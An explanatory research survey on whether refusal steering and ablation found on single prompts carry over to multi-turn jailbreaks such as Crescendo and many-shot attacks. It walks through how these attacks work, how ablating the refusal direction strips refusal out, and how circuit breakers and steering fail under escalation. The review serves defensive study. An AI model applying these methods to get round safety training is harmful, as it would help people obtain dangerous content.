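# Do refusal steering and ablation found on single prompts transfer to multi-turn attacks?

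## Refusal directions, multi-turn attacks and the transfer tests

Refusal steering techniques make a chat model refuse more or fewer requests by changing numbers inside the model while it runs. A researcher finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusal, then strengthens or removes it. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, and they usually shift that balance with more training, which steering doesn't require.

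Researchers usually find refusal directions using single prompts with no earlier conversation. Many successful attacks on chat models instead lead the model to a harmful answer over several turns, or fill a long prompt with examples of an assistant that complies. It is an open question whether a direction found on single prompts still controls refusal under these attacks. The answer would help show whether steering can work as a defence, and whether the direction is the whole mechanism of refusal or only the part that short prompts reveal.

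### The residual stream and three ways to change it

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each, called the residual stream. The vector starts out representing the token alone. Each layer adds to it twice, first through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then through a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so an edit at one layer changes the input to every later layer.

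Write h for the residual-stream vector at some layer and token position. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged h over each set. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean of h on harmful prompts) − (mean of h on harmless prompts)

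They computed this at every layer and at each template token between the user's request and the model's answer, where the model has processed the whole request but written nothing yet. They then tested each resulting candidate direction on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. For each model, they kept the candidate whose removal lowered refusal the most, provided that adding it induced refusal of harmless prompts, removing it left the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it did not come from the last fifth of the layers. So they chose r for how well it controls refusal, which they tested only on single prompts.

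The first intervention is activation addition:

h′ = h + αr

Arditi and colleagues added r without scaling it (α = 1), at the layer it came from and at all token positions. Later papers, including *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), make the coefficient α explicit. A positive α steers the model toward refusal and a negative α steers it away, more strongly as the magnitude of α increases.

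The second is directional ablation:

h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one, and the number r̂·h measures how far h points along it. After the subtraction, h has no component along r. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token position so that no later layer could add the component back.

Adding or subtracting r shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes only the component along r that is already there, which may be very small on a harmless prompt. Subtraction therefore had a larger side effect on Llama-3 8B Instruct. The loss on the model's own answers to harmless prompts, which is higher when the model gives those answers lower probability, was 0.195 with no intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under subtraction.

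The third intervention works on a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites h as a long list of mostly zero activations, many of them interpretable, and then rebuilds h from the list. Clamping holds one entry of that list at a fixed value c. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the formal version: encode h, replace the activation zᵢ of feature i with c, decode, and optionally add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. With that correction and a linear decoder, the arithmetic reduces to

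h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the vector that the decoder writes for feature i. Clamping is therefore a kind of addition with a variable dose. It pushes hardest where the feature is silent and does nothing where the feature already stands at c. Clamping to zero removes the feature's contribution, which makes it the nearest SAE counterpart of ablation. Still, dᵢ need not point the same way as r, and O'Brien and colleagues call it unclear whether findings about steering with vectors carry over to SAE features.

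### What the single-prompt experiments established

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They tested ablation on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unaltered models refused nearly all of these requests, but with r ablated they refused less often and gave more unsafe answers. Each answer was scored twice, once by looking for stock refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The two scores can disagree, since a model may apologise and then comply, or comply but give a useless answer. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, ablation cut the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 rated safe from 97% to 15%.

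To test addition, the researchers used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday tasks. The models normally answered these but began refusing them when the refusal direction r was added. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

They concluded from the two results that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". This is fair for the prompts they tried, since removing r mostly eliminated refusal and adding it caused refusal. But each prompt was a single instruction with no conversation before it. They describe the paper as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction, and concede that r may represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

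One result in the same paper suggests that earlier text affects how well ablation works. Models with r permanently ablated were tested on a second set of 159 harmful requests, from the HarmBench benchmark. Llama-2 7B gave the harmful answer 79.9% of the time with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) and 22.6% with its default one. For Llama-2 13B the rate fell from 61.0% to 6.9%. Only the system prompt had changed. Qwen 7B gave the harmful answer 74.8% of the time without a system prompt, 79.2% with its own and 75.5% with Llama-2's safety-heavy one. Across 12 different system prompts, the rate of harmful answers had a standard deviation of 23.3 points for Llama-2 7B and 5.9 for Qwen 7B. These tests varied the system prompt rather than the conversation, and an answer that isn't harmful is not always a refusal. Even so, the effect of ablation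 depends heavily on context for at least one model family, so the JailbreakBench figures can't be assumed to hold at turn eight of a dialogue.

Later work also complicates the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) cites findings of several independent refusal directions, and of multidimensional cones of them. It argues that successfully steering refusal by adding one direction does not by itself establish that the direction gives reliable control.

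There is still good reason to expect some transfer. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful requests with and without an adversarial suffix, a nearly nonsensical string that stops the model from refusing. With the suffix attached, the similarity between the model's activations and r dropped to about the level of harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally write most strongly along r had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a similar drop for adversarial prompts. If multi-turn attacks also work by weakening the signal along r, then restoring that signal should restore refusal. This is the simplest hypothesis, but the evidence for it comes from single-prompt attacks. It also leaves open which signal an attack weakens, since models appear to represent harmfulness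 and refusal separately, and some jailbreaks weaken only refusal, according to work that *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) builds on.

### Escalation and many-shot attacks

An escalation attack reaches a forbidden request by small steps. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced the standard example, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker opens with an innocuous question on a related topic, then asks for a little more each turn, often by referring to what the model has just written. No single message has to look harmful. The attack relies largely on the model's own replies, and Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where a person who has agreed to something small becomes more likely to agree to something larger. When a model refused, they usually edited the question and resubmitted it, so a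 finished transcript may show none of the refusals. With at most four attempts per task, they succeeded on nearly every task against the chat systems of the time, including those built on GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3.

A many-shot attack works by volume. The attacker writes a long fictitious dialogue in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, and puts the real request at the end. In 2024 Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that on Claude 2.0 the attack failed entirely with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. In between, its strength followed a power law. With n examples, the average negative log-probability of the harmful answer was

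C·n^(−β) + K

so the answer grew steadily more likely as n rose. Ordinary learning from examples in the prompt follows the same kind of curve, which suggests that the attack exploits a general ability of the model. Further safety training lowered the chance of a harmful answer at the start of the curve but did not reduce the exponent β, the rate at which extra examples wore the model down. The examples also had to be varied. For a target request about deception, examples from every other category worked, while examples about discrimination alone did not.

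Escalation and many-shot attacks are both called "multi-turn", somewhat loosely. The target model writes the earlier replies itself in an escalation attack, while a many-shot attack sends it the whole dialogue as one query, with replies it did not write.

### Four tests and what they predict

Two interventions and two attacks give four basic tests of transfer. In each test, the refusal direction r comes from single prompts and stays fixed. The same tests apply to an SAE feature, where clamping the feature to a high value replaces addition and clamping it to zero replaces ablation.

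| Test | Conversations it needs | If r works as it does on single prompts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add r under escalation | Those that ended in a harmful answer | Refusal returns, so later layers can still turn the signal into refusal | The earlier turns act downstream of r, or by a route that r does not touch |
| Add r under many-shot | Long prompts that drew a harmful answer | Refusal returns, or the attack needs more examples | The examples favour compliance strongly enough to override the signal |
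| Ablate r under escalation | Those in which the model still refuses at a late turn | Refusal disappears, so late refusal depends on r | Something other than r can produce refusal once a conversation is under way |
| Ablate r under many-shot | Prompts with examples that the model still refuses | Refusal disappears, so refusal amid examples depends on r | Something other than r sustains refusal despite the examples |

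The second column differs between addition and ablation because addition can restore refusal only where it has failed, while ablation can remove it only where it survives. A researcher who ablates r after an attack has succeeded learns nothing, because the answer is harmful with or without the ablation. Suitable conversations for the ablation tests are therefore hard to collect. Published attacks are designed to succeed, and the conversations in which a model still refuses at a late turn are an unusual subset, perhaps with clumsier escalation or a more blatant last request. Many-shot prompts are easier to work with because researchers can vary the number of examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) notes that with only a handful of examples, the safety-trained response still appears.

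Success also means different things in the two kinds of test. Restoring refusal by adding r after an escalation does not show that the escalation worked by weakening r. The same addition made Gemma 7B refuse to discuss yoga when there had been no attack, so a large enough addition may produce refusal whatever the earlier turns did. To argue that the attack weakened r, a researcher must also measure the signal along r over the conversation and show that adding back roughly the missing amount is enough to restore refusal.

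Failure under addition is also hard to interpret, because α may have been too small. In the many-shot case, if a fixed push behaves like safety training, it will delay the attack without changing β. An experiment with one prompt length could then show complete success or complete failure, depending on the length. Finding out whether the push changes β or only delays the attack requires testing a series of lengths.

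Ablation has no strength to tune, so its failures are more informative than those of addition. If a model still refuses at turn eight with r removed at every layer and position, some part of the model outside r is producing the refusal. This result bears directly on functional completeness. A proposed mechanism is functionally complete over a range of inputs if it contains every part that contributes to the behaviour on those inputs, and interpretability researchers have formal criteria for this property. Addition can show that r is enough to cause refusal, but not that r is the only cause.

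### Replayed tests, live tests and harmless controls

A transfer test can be replayed or live. In a replayed test, the researcher feeds the altered model a fixed conversation, usually one that an attacker held with the unaltered model, and looks at the final answer. The altered and unaltered models receive the same text, so any difference in their answers comes from the intervention. In a live test, the attacker talks to the altered model from the first turn and responds to its answers.

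Replayed and live tests can give very different results for escalation attacks. Russinovich and colleagues observe that fixed datasets of these attacks are hard to build because each turn depends on the particular model's previous reply. A replay therefore includes earlier answers that the altered model might never have given. If researchers add r throughout a live test, the model may refuse at turn two, and the escalation the test was meant to study never happens. The attack success rate will drop, but the experiment will have shown only that steering works on a nearly fresh prompt. Alternatively, the attacker may get around the refusal. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes a version of Crescendo in which an attacking model writes each prompt from the conversation so far, revises it based on the target's response, and retries after a refusal. A defence that restores refusal in nine replays out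 of ten could do much worse against an attacker that keeps rephrasing.

Ablation has the reverse problem, because a live attacker facing a model with r removed will probably get the harmful answer early, and the test will never reach the late refusals it needs. So replay suits questions about mechanism, especially for ablation, and a live test is better for measuring a defence. Many-shot attacks mostly avoid this issue because the attacker writes the whole text in advance, although a determined attacker can always add examples.

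Researchers must also choose which token positions to steer in long contexts. "All token positions" means a few dozen tokens for a JailbreakBench request, but nearly 70,000 in attacks that Anil and colleagues ran. Adding r to all of them changes how the model processes every example, while adding it only from the final request onwards leaves the examples as they were. Either method could succeed where the other fails.

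Any test of whether an intervention restores refusal also needs harmless conversations for comparison. They help measure selectivity, which is how far the intervention raises refusal of harmful requests without raising refusal of harmless ones in matched contexts. Suppose that adding the refusal direction raises refusal at the end of an escalation from 10% to 80%. If it also raises refusal to 80% in friendly ten-turn conversations about the same subject, the intervention is not selective and has made the model unusable. Harmless single prompts are not enough for this comparison, because a steering strength that causes no refusals on short questions may cause them after ten turns on a sensitive but legitimate topic.

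An appendix to *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) shows the logic on a smaller scale. It tests a direction associated with a defensive training method in three ways: adding it to the original model on jailbreak prompts, subtracting it from the trained model on jailbreak prompts, and adding it on benign prompts to count false refusals. Adding the direction induced refusal on about 34% of jailbreaks with a Gemma model and 53% with GPT-OSS, but GPT-OSS's results in the other two conditions did not hold up when the researchers read the answers themselves. For a multi-turn attack, the benign condition would need whole conversations that match the attacks in length and topic and end in a request the model should answer.

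## Amplifying one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini against Crescendo

An early direct test of transfer, from November 2024, used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that had already been through extensive safety training. O'Brien and colleagues found an SAE feature on a single prompt, clamped it to a high value, and ran live, automated Crescendo attacks against the altered model.

### Finding the feature

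The researchers trained SAEs at every sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini and used the one at layer 6, which had by far the lowest training loss. It has 24,576 features, 32 of which can be active at a time. To find candidates, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. It refused, and they collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. This single prompt is much weaker evidence than the hundreds used to find the refusal direction.

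They then clamped each candidate feature to 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a test set of harmful and harmless single prompts, many of them written to mislead the model. Feature 22373 raised refusal of harmful prompts the most, from about 58% to 97%, but also raised refusal of harmless ones from about 6% to 65%. Feature 20528 came second, raising refusal to 84% on harmful prompts and only 18% on harmless ones.

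O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373 for their main experiments because its effect was stronger than that of feature 20528, but it was also much less selective. The gap between the two refusal rates was 52 points in the unaltered model, 66 points with 20528 and 32 points with 22373. Their Crescendo results are for 22373, so they can't show how 20528 would have done in a conversation.

### Results on five topics

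GPT-4o ran the attacks with the version of Crescendo in PyRIT, an open-source toolkit for testing AI systems. It had up to ten turns per conversation and could backtrack and retry when Phi-3 Mini resisted. The attacks had five goals, all from the original Crescendo paper: instructions for a Molotov cocktail, vaccine misinformation, a text blaming the gender pay gap on women's choices, malware, and a white-supremacist manifesto. Phi-3 Mini refuses all five when a user asks directly. The researchers ran 90 to 110 conversations per topic and counted an attack as successful if Phi-3 Mini produced the harmful content at any turn.

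| Topic | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molotov | 87.63% | 76.15% | 45.45% | 96.60% |
| Vaccine | 21.88% | 17.76% | 17.17% | 7.10% |
| Pay | 23.66% | 27.52% | 17.35% | 28.60% |
| Malware | 79.78% | 41.35% | 40.40% | 7.82% |
| Manifesto | 66.67% | 50.94% | 42.55% | 6.67% |
| Average | 55.92% | 42.74% | 32.58% | 29.36% |

Clamping the feature at 10 lowered the average attack success rate by 13.18 points, and clamping it at 12 lowered the rate by 23.34 points. With about 100 conversations per topic, the standard error of these differences is just under 3 points, so both drops are very unlikely to be chance. The standard error for a single topic is around 6 points, so the rise of about 4 points on "Pay" at clamp 10 and the small drops on "Vaccine" could easily be noise. Nearly all the clear improvement came from the three topics where the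 attack had worked best before clamping.

The feature came from a refusal on the Molotov topic, so that topic needs a separate check. With Molotov excluded, the average still falls from 48.0% to 29.4% at clamp 12. This is a relative reduction of 39%, compared with 42% when Molotov is included, so the effect extends well beyond the topic that supplied the feature. However, most of the further gain between clamp 10 and clamp 12 comes from Molotov.

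### How much of the single-turn effect carries over

On single prompts the same feature did far more. Phi-3 Mini refused 58.33% of WildGuard's harmful prompts without steering, 90.65% at clamp 10 and 96.02% at clamp 12. One way to compare the two settings is to ask what share of the original failures each clamp removed:

- At clamp 12, WildGuard failures fell by 37.69 points out of 41.67, or about 90%. Crescendo successes fell by 23.34 points out of 55.92, or about 42%.
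- At clamp 10, the shares were about 78% on WildGuard and 24% on Crescendo.

These ratios are only a rough guide. A WildGuard failure is any answer that a classifier did not label as a refusal, even if it is useless to an attacker, while a Crescendo success requires harmful content. WildGuard prompts are also fixed, whereas the Crescendo attacker could change course after a refusal and needed only one success in ten turns. The 250 prompts used to choose the feature came from the same WildGuard test set as the final score, which probably makes the single-turn result look slightly better than it is.

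In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues also tested the same feature and five topics against PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a single prompt based on the target's answers. PAIR's attack success rate was 91.44% without steering, 41.10% at clamp 10 and 10.01% at clamp 12. Clamp 10 therefore removed about 55% of PAIR's successes and clamp 12 about 89%, compared with 24% and 42% of Crescendo's. For the Molotov topic at clamp 12, PAIR succeeded 6.25% of the time and Crescendo 45.45%, although PAIR had been the stronger attack on the unaltered model.

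Most of the gap therefore remains when the attacker is adaptive and both attacks have the same goals. The attacks may still differ in the number of attempts allowed and in how a judge scores them, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute the weaker Crescendo result to the choice of metric.

Adversarial suffixes were much easier to stop than Crescendo. Clamping features 22373 and 20528 together to 4 cut the success rate of suffixes optimised against the unsteered Phi-3 Mini from 53.75% to 13.00%, and clamping them to 6 cut it to 3.25%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the suffixes suppress refusal features, so holding those features on undoes the attack. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues' evidence that a suffix lowers the signal along the refusal direction. Crescendo still worked against a clamp twice as high, though on one feature instead of two, which suggests that escalation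 does more than switch that signal off.

Single-prompt scores also poorly predict how the paper's other defences perform against escalation. One defence forces 64 attention heads to concentrate on a safety-focused system prompt. It raised refusal of WildGuard's harmful prompts to 91.60%, slightly above clamp 10, yet Crescendo's average success rose to 67.70%. The system prompt alone achieved only 69.50% refusal on WildGuard but lowered Crescendo's average success to 29.36%, less than with either clamp. On Molotov, however, the attack succeeded 96.60% of the time.

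### Selective refusal, blanket refusal or damage

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the safety gains from feature 22373 generalise across single-turn and multi-turn settings. The attack success rate fell in both, but it can fall for reasons that have little to do with recognising harm.

One possible reason is blanket refusal. Refusals of harmless WildGuard prompts rose from 6.03% without steering to 40.63% at clamp 10 and 68.36% at clamp 12. A model that refuses this often will stop some attacks by declining to take part in the conversation. The attacker still won almost a third of conversations at clamp 12, so even very heavy refusal on single prompts did not reliably prevent attacks over ten turns.

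The other possible reason is damage to the model's abilities:

| Test | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.00% | 60.11% | 53.82% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% |

Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25%, so at clamp 12 the model had lost about three quarters of its margin over chance. The steered model had developed a strong tendency to choose option C, and the researchers found no refusals in its benchmark answers, so refusals did not cause the drop. A model that has lost more than half its score in school mathematics may also fail to write working malware, and a useless answer counts as a failed attack, just as a refusal does.

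But damage alone does not seem to produce refusals. In the 250-prompt search, the researchers also clamped a feature that makes the model talk about philosophy. This feature can hurt benchmark scores even more than the refusal feature does, yet refusal of harmful prompts fell to 34%. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3 models, where steering with a random feature cut refusal to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. So feature 22373 has a specific link to refusal, but it is still unclear how much of the Crescendo result depends on that link.

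Two controls would help settle it. Running Crescendo with the philosophy feature clamped would show how far damage alone lowers attack success. Running matched harmless conversations would measure selectivity, which the paper tested only with single prompts from WildGuard and a similar test set, XSTest. Until then, clamp 10 gives the cleaner estimate of what the feature does under escalation because it did less damage, though it also prevented fewer of Crescendo's successes, about a quarter.

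### One feature among many

Feature 22373 may also be only a small part of what produces refusal. O'Brien and colleagues found other features that raised refusal when clamped, which they take as a sign that no single feature mediates the model's natural refusals. With 22373 and 20528 clamped together, the model refused 98.81% of WildGuard's harmful prompts, but also 90.26% of the harmless ones, and its MMLU score fell to 25.97%, about what guessing would give.

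Later work on single prompts found many more features. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of SAE features whose removal turns a refusal into a harmful answer. Across 861 harmful prompts, they found 110 distinct features in Llama-3.1 8B and 2,538 in Gemma-2 2B. Of these, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts where they mattered. When the researchers left these inactive features out of the ablation, many of the jailbreaks stopped working, and in Gemma successes fell from roughly 280 to 103. They conclude that removing some features causes inactive ones to switch on and restore the refusal.

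This redundancy is mainly a problem for ablation, because a backup can take over when a feature is removed. It also limits amplification, because holding one feature high reproduces only part of the activity in a normal refusal. That may be enough to make the model refuse a short prompt, but after several turns of compliance, the model could need a stronger or broader intervention.

O'Brien and colleagues propose reducing the side effects by steering only when a classifier flags a prompt as unsafe. Escalation gives such a classifier little to detect. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tested a related trigger based on the model's activations at the last token. It fired on 93.0% of harmful prompts alone and on 89.5% when a benign question and answer on the same topic came first. The small drop is encouraging, but the last message in that test was still an openly harmful request.

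### A later test with the refusal direction

O'Brien and colleagues repeated their single-prompt tests on Llama 3.1 8B but did not run Crescendo on it, so their multi-turn result comes from one feature in one small model. The closest later test uses the refusal direction instead of an SAE feature. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, included it as a baseline for a new defence on Qwen3.5-4B. They extracted the direction from the output of block 12 (of 32, counting from zero), using Arditi and colleagues' method and original prompts, and added it at every token position with α = 0.3. They chose 0.3 over 0.15 and 0.5 because it gave the best defence with an acceptable rate of false refusals. Those trials included multi-turn attacks, so the choice of strength should, if anything, favour the direction.

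This experiment tests many attacks on one model, with harmful goals drawn from a common pool and one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Crescendo had ten turns plus up to ten retries after refusals. ActorAttack, the other multi-turn attack, approaches the goal through a network of related people and things, and typically used 21 to 27 queries. The first four attacks in the table disguise a request within a single fixed prompt, and best-of-75 tries 75 randomly garbled versions of the request.

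| Attack | Success without steering | Reduction with refusal direction | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 35.2% | 22.1 points | 63% |
| CodeAttack | 24.7% | 20.1 points | 81% |
| ReNeLLM | 23.6% | 19.3 points | 82% |
| Pliny | 56.0% | 34.4 points | 61% |
| Best-of-75 | 76.1% | 51.8 points | 68% |
| PAIR | 44.3% | 40.6 points | 92% |
| Crescendo | 99.2% | 8.3 points | 8% |
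| ActorAttack | 95.0% | 6.9 points | 7% |

The refusal direction removed at least 61% of successes for every single-turn attack, but at most 8% for each of the two multi-turn attacks. Both multi-turn reductions are statistically distinguishable from zero (95% margins of 3.6 points for Crescendo and 4.3 for ActorAttack), so the effect did transfer, but only slightly.

Repeated attempts may explain part of this contrast. If an attacker gets 20 independent tries and each works with probability 0.21, at least one will work about 99% of the time. Cutting that probability to 0.11 only lowers the attacker's success rate to about 90%, which is close to what happened with Crescendo. PAIR had 15 tries per goal, and the same calculation puts its chance of success per try at 3.8% without steering and 0.25% with it. By this estimate, steering cut the chance per try fifteenfold for PAIR but only twofold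 for Crescendo, which suggests that retries explain only part of the gap. The calculation is crude, because the turns of a Crescendo conversation build on each other and are not independent attempts.

Lowet and Kurzeja placed up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses in front of the Pliny attack. The refusal direction kept working at every length they tried, while safety system prompts became less effective as the text got longer and eventually did worse than no prompt. This makes it more likely that steering fails against escalating conversations because of their content, and not merely their length.

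The side effects were much milder than in Phi-3 Mini. False refusals on XSTest rose by 10.1 points from a baseline of 5.0%, and scores on MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed. This gentler intervention removed 8% of Crescendo's successes, compared with 42% for the destructive one in Phi-3 Mini. We would expect this gap if damage and blanket refusal caused much of the drop in Phi-3 Mini, but the comparison can't prove it, because the models, attackers, judges and kinds of intervention all differ. The ranking of defences also changed. The safety system prompt that Lowet and Kurzeja tested cut Crescendo's success rate by only 3.2 points, less than steering did.

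Their own defence did better. They trained small add-ons to the model on synthetic stories and advice showing ethical behaviour, with no harmful requests or jailbreaks, and subtracted the effect of similar add-ons trained on neutral text. The version that modifies the model's weights lowered Crescendo's success rate by 24 points and ActorAttack's by 36, on average across three training runs. A version that adds learned vectors to the residual stream lowered them by an average of 15 and 44 points. The learned vectors were at right angles to the refusal direction at the layer where the researchers compared the two. So there is at least one other way to make Qwen3.5-4B resist escalation that the single-prompt method did not find.

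The weight-based version gave extra protection, but it lowered scores on a coding benchmark by about 20 points and raised false refusals on XSTest by 7 to 35 points, depending on the training run. When the researchers varied the strength of each method, it still balanced stopping multi-turn attacks and answering harmless requests better than the refusal direction did. They report broadly similar trends on Llama, Gemma and Nemotron models, with somewhat smaller and more variable effects.

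Steering with the refusal direction did slightly better in a separate audit in the same paper. An auditor model led Qwen3.5-4B through scenarios of up to fifteen turns, and a judge rated its behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Steering lowered the score for helping with cyber, biological or chemical harm from 7.0 to 5.3, but with only ten scenarios the margin of error was 1.6 points, nearly as large as the effect. The score for feeding a user's delusions fell more clearly, from 8.6 to 2.8. Adding the refusal direction may therefore improve behaviour in long conversations more than it improves resistance to a determined attacker.

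### Stronger attackers and defences built for dialogue

Neither experiment shows how well steering would hold up against an attacker who knows about it. *MASCing* (2026), which steers how a mixture-of-experts model routes text between its parts, uses a stricter version of Crescendo. It tells the attacking model that the target has a fixed steering mask and instructs it to look for wordings the mask misses. The attacker gets five independent trials per goal and needs only one success. Feature clamping and activation addition are also fixed interventions, so the same kind of test would suit them.

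Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, model how a dialogue's state changes from turn to turn and train a safety predictor that detects and filters harmful queries as the context evolves. They report that this protects against multi-turn attacks better than safety training, prompt-based steering or lightweight guardrail models. Although they call the method steering, it screens queries and learns from how dialogues develop, so its success is not evidence that a feature or direction found on single prompts transfers to multi-turn attacks.

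## What escalation does to harm and refusal signals learned from single prompts

Clamping a feature in Phi-3 Mini and adding the refusal direction to Qwen3.5-4B both stopped a much smaller share of Crescendo attacks than of single-prompt attacks. To find out why, one can read a model's activations during an escalation and see which safety signals have changed. Two papers do this, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the model comes to represent its own harmful answers as benign. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) concludes that harmfulness becomes easier to detect as the conversation goes on, and that the attacks succeed for some other reason.

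If the harm signal survives escalation but no longer leads to refusal, a steering defence could still use it to identify conversations that need a refusal. If the signal fades, nothing inside the model marks out those conversations.

### Harmfulness and refusal on single prompts

The idea that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B on single prompts. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the answer begins. Attention carries information from the whole request to both positions, but the template tokens also affect refusal. When the researchers left them out, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3%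 in Qwen2.

They then looked at the model's mistakes, in which it accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model had accepted still resembled other harmful requests. At the last template token, they resembled harmless requests that the model had accepted. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. So the first position mostly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse it.

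Taking the difference between means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which are nearly orthogonal in Llama-2 (cosine similarity about 0.1). Adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests. With each direction added at its best layer, Llama-3 refused 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

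To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests switched answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request. The evidence about the refusal direction is a little weaker because "No" is also a word of refusal, so the direction could change the assessment slightly and still push the answer towards "No".

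Among the jailbreaks examined, adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, in some cases while the harm signal stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harm signal. Escalation could plausibly lower either signal.

### Circuit breakers against Crescendo

Bullwinkel and colleagues started from the failure of a different defence, circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Circuit breakers change the model's weights through training, so they need no steering vector at run time. The training uses a circuit breaker set of harmful exchanges and a retain set of ordinary instructional conversations, safe requests that sound dangerous, and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals.

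On the harmful set, the training minimises

ReLU(cos(h_original, h_new))

where h_original and h_new are the activations of the original and altered models on the same text. The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles. On the retain set, the training minimises the distance between h_original and h_new, so that the model's normal behaviour survives. The first loss dominates early in training, and by the end the two have equal weight. If the altered model starts to write something harmful, its activations should move somewhere that later layers can't use, and the answer turns into a refusal or gibberish.

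Zou and colleagues also removed the harmful request from some training examples and kept only the harmful answer, so that the circuit breaker would still work after an attack had got past the model's refusals. In principle, it should react to harmful output however the attacker obtained it, including through a friendly conversation.

The method worked well against single-turn attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut the average success rate across nine attacks and plain harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%. One of the nine attacks steers the model's activations away from refusal, and its success rate fell from 91.2% to 8.7%, so the protection can't depend mainly on the refusal signal. Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations.

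Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version with circuit breakers. They tested ten harmful goals 20 times each, allowing up to ten turns and ten backtracks per run. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the circuit-breaker version. Circuit breakers removed about 16% of Crescendo's successes, compared with 90% across the single-turn tests. They removed 60% against PAIR, which also adapts to the target's answers.

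The ten-point drop has a standard error of about five points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from near zero to about twenty points. About two thirds of the drop came from two goals, the Molotov manual and a blog post promoting self-harm. For some other goals, such as the methamphetamine recipe, attack success barely changed.

The 3.8% figure also doesn't hold for circuit breakers in every setting. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested them against four jailbreaks, none of them Crescendo. Circuit breakers cut average attack success from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. They can therefore do badly without Crescendo-style escalation, so the success rates alone don't show that Crescendo's earlier turns caused the failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the activations to test that.

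### Harmful answers that look benign in context

They examined in detail five Crescendo conversations that succeeded against both the original and the hardened model. They wrote these by hand because the automated judge did not always agree with their criteria for a successful attack.

The researchers replayed the conversation with the same final harmful answer each time, but varied how many of the earlier turns came before it. They measured the activations on the answer's tokens. Because the answer's wording was fixed, any difference in those activations must come from the context.

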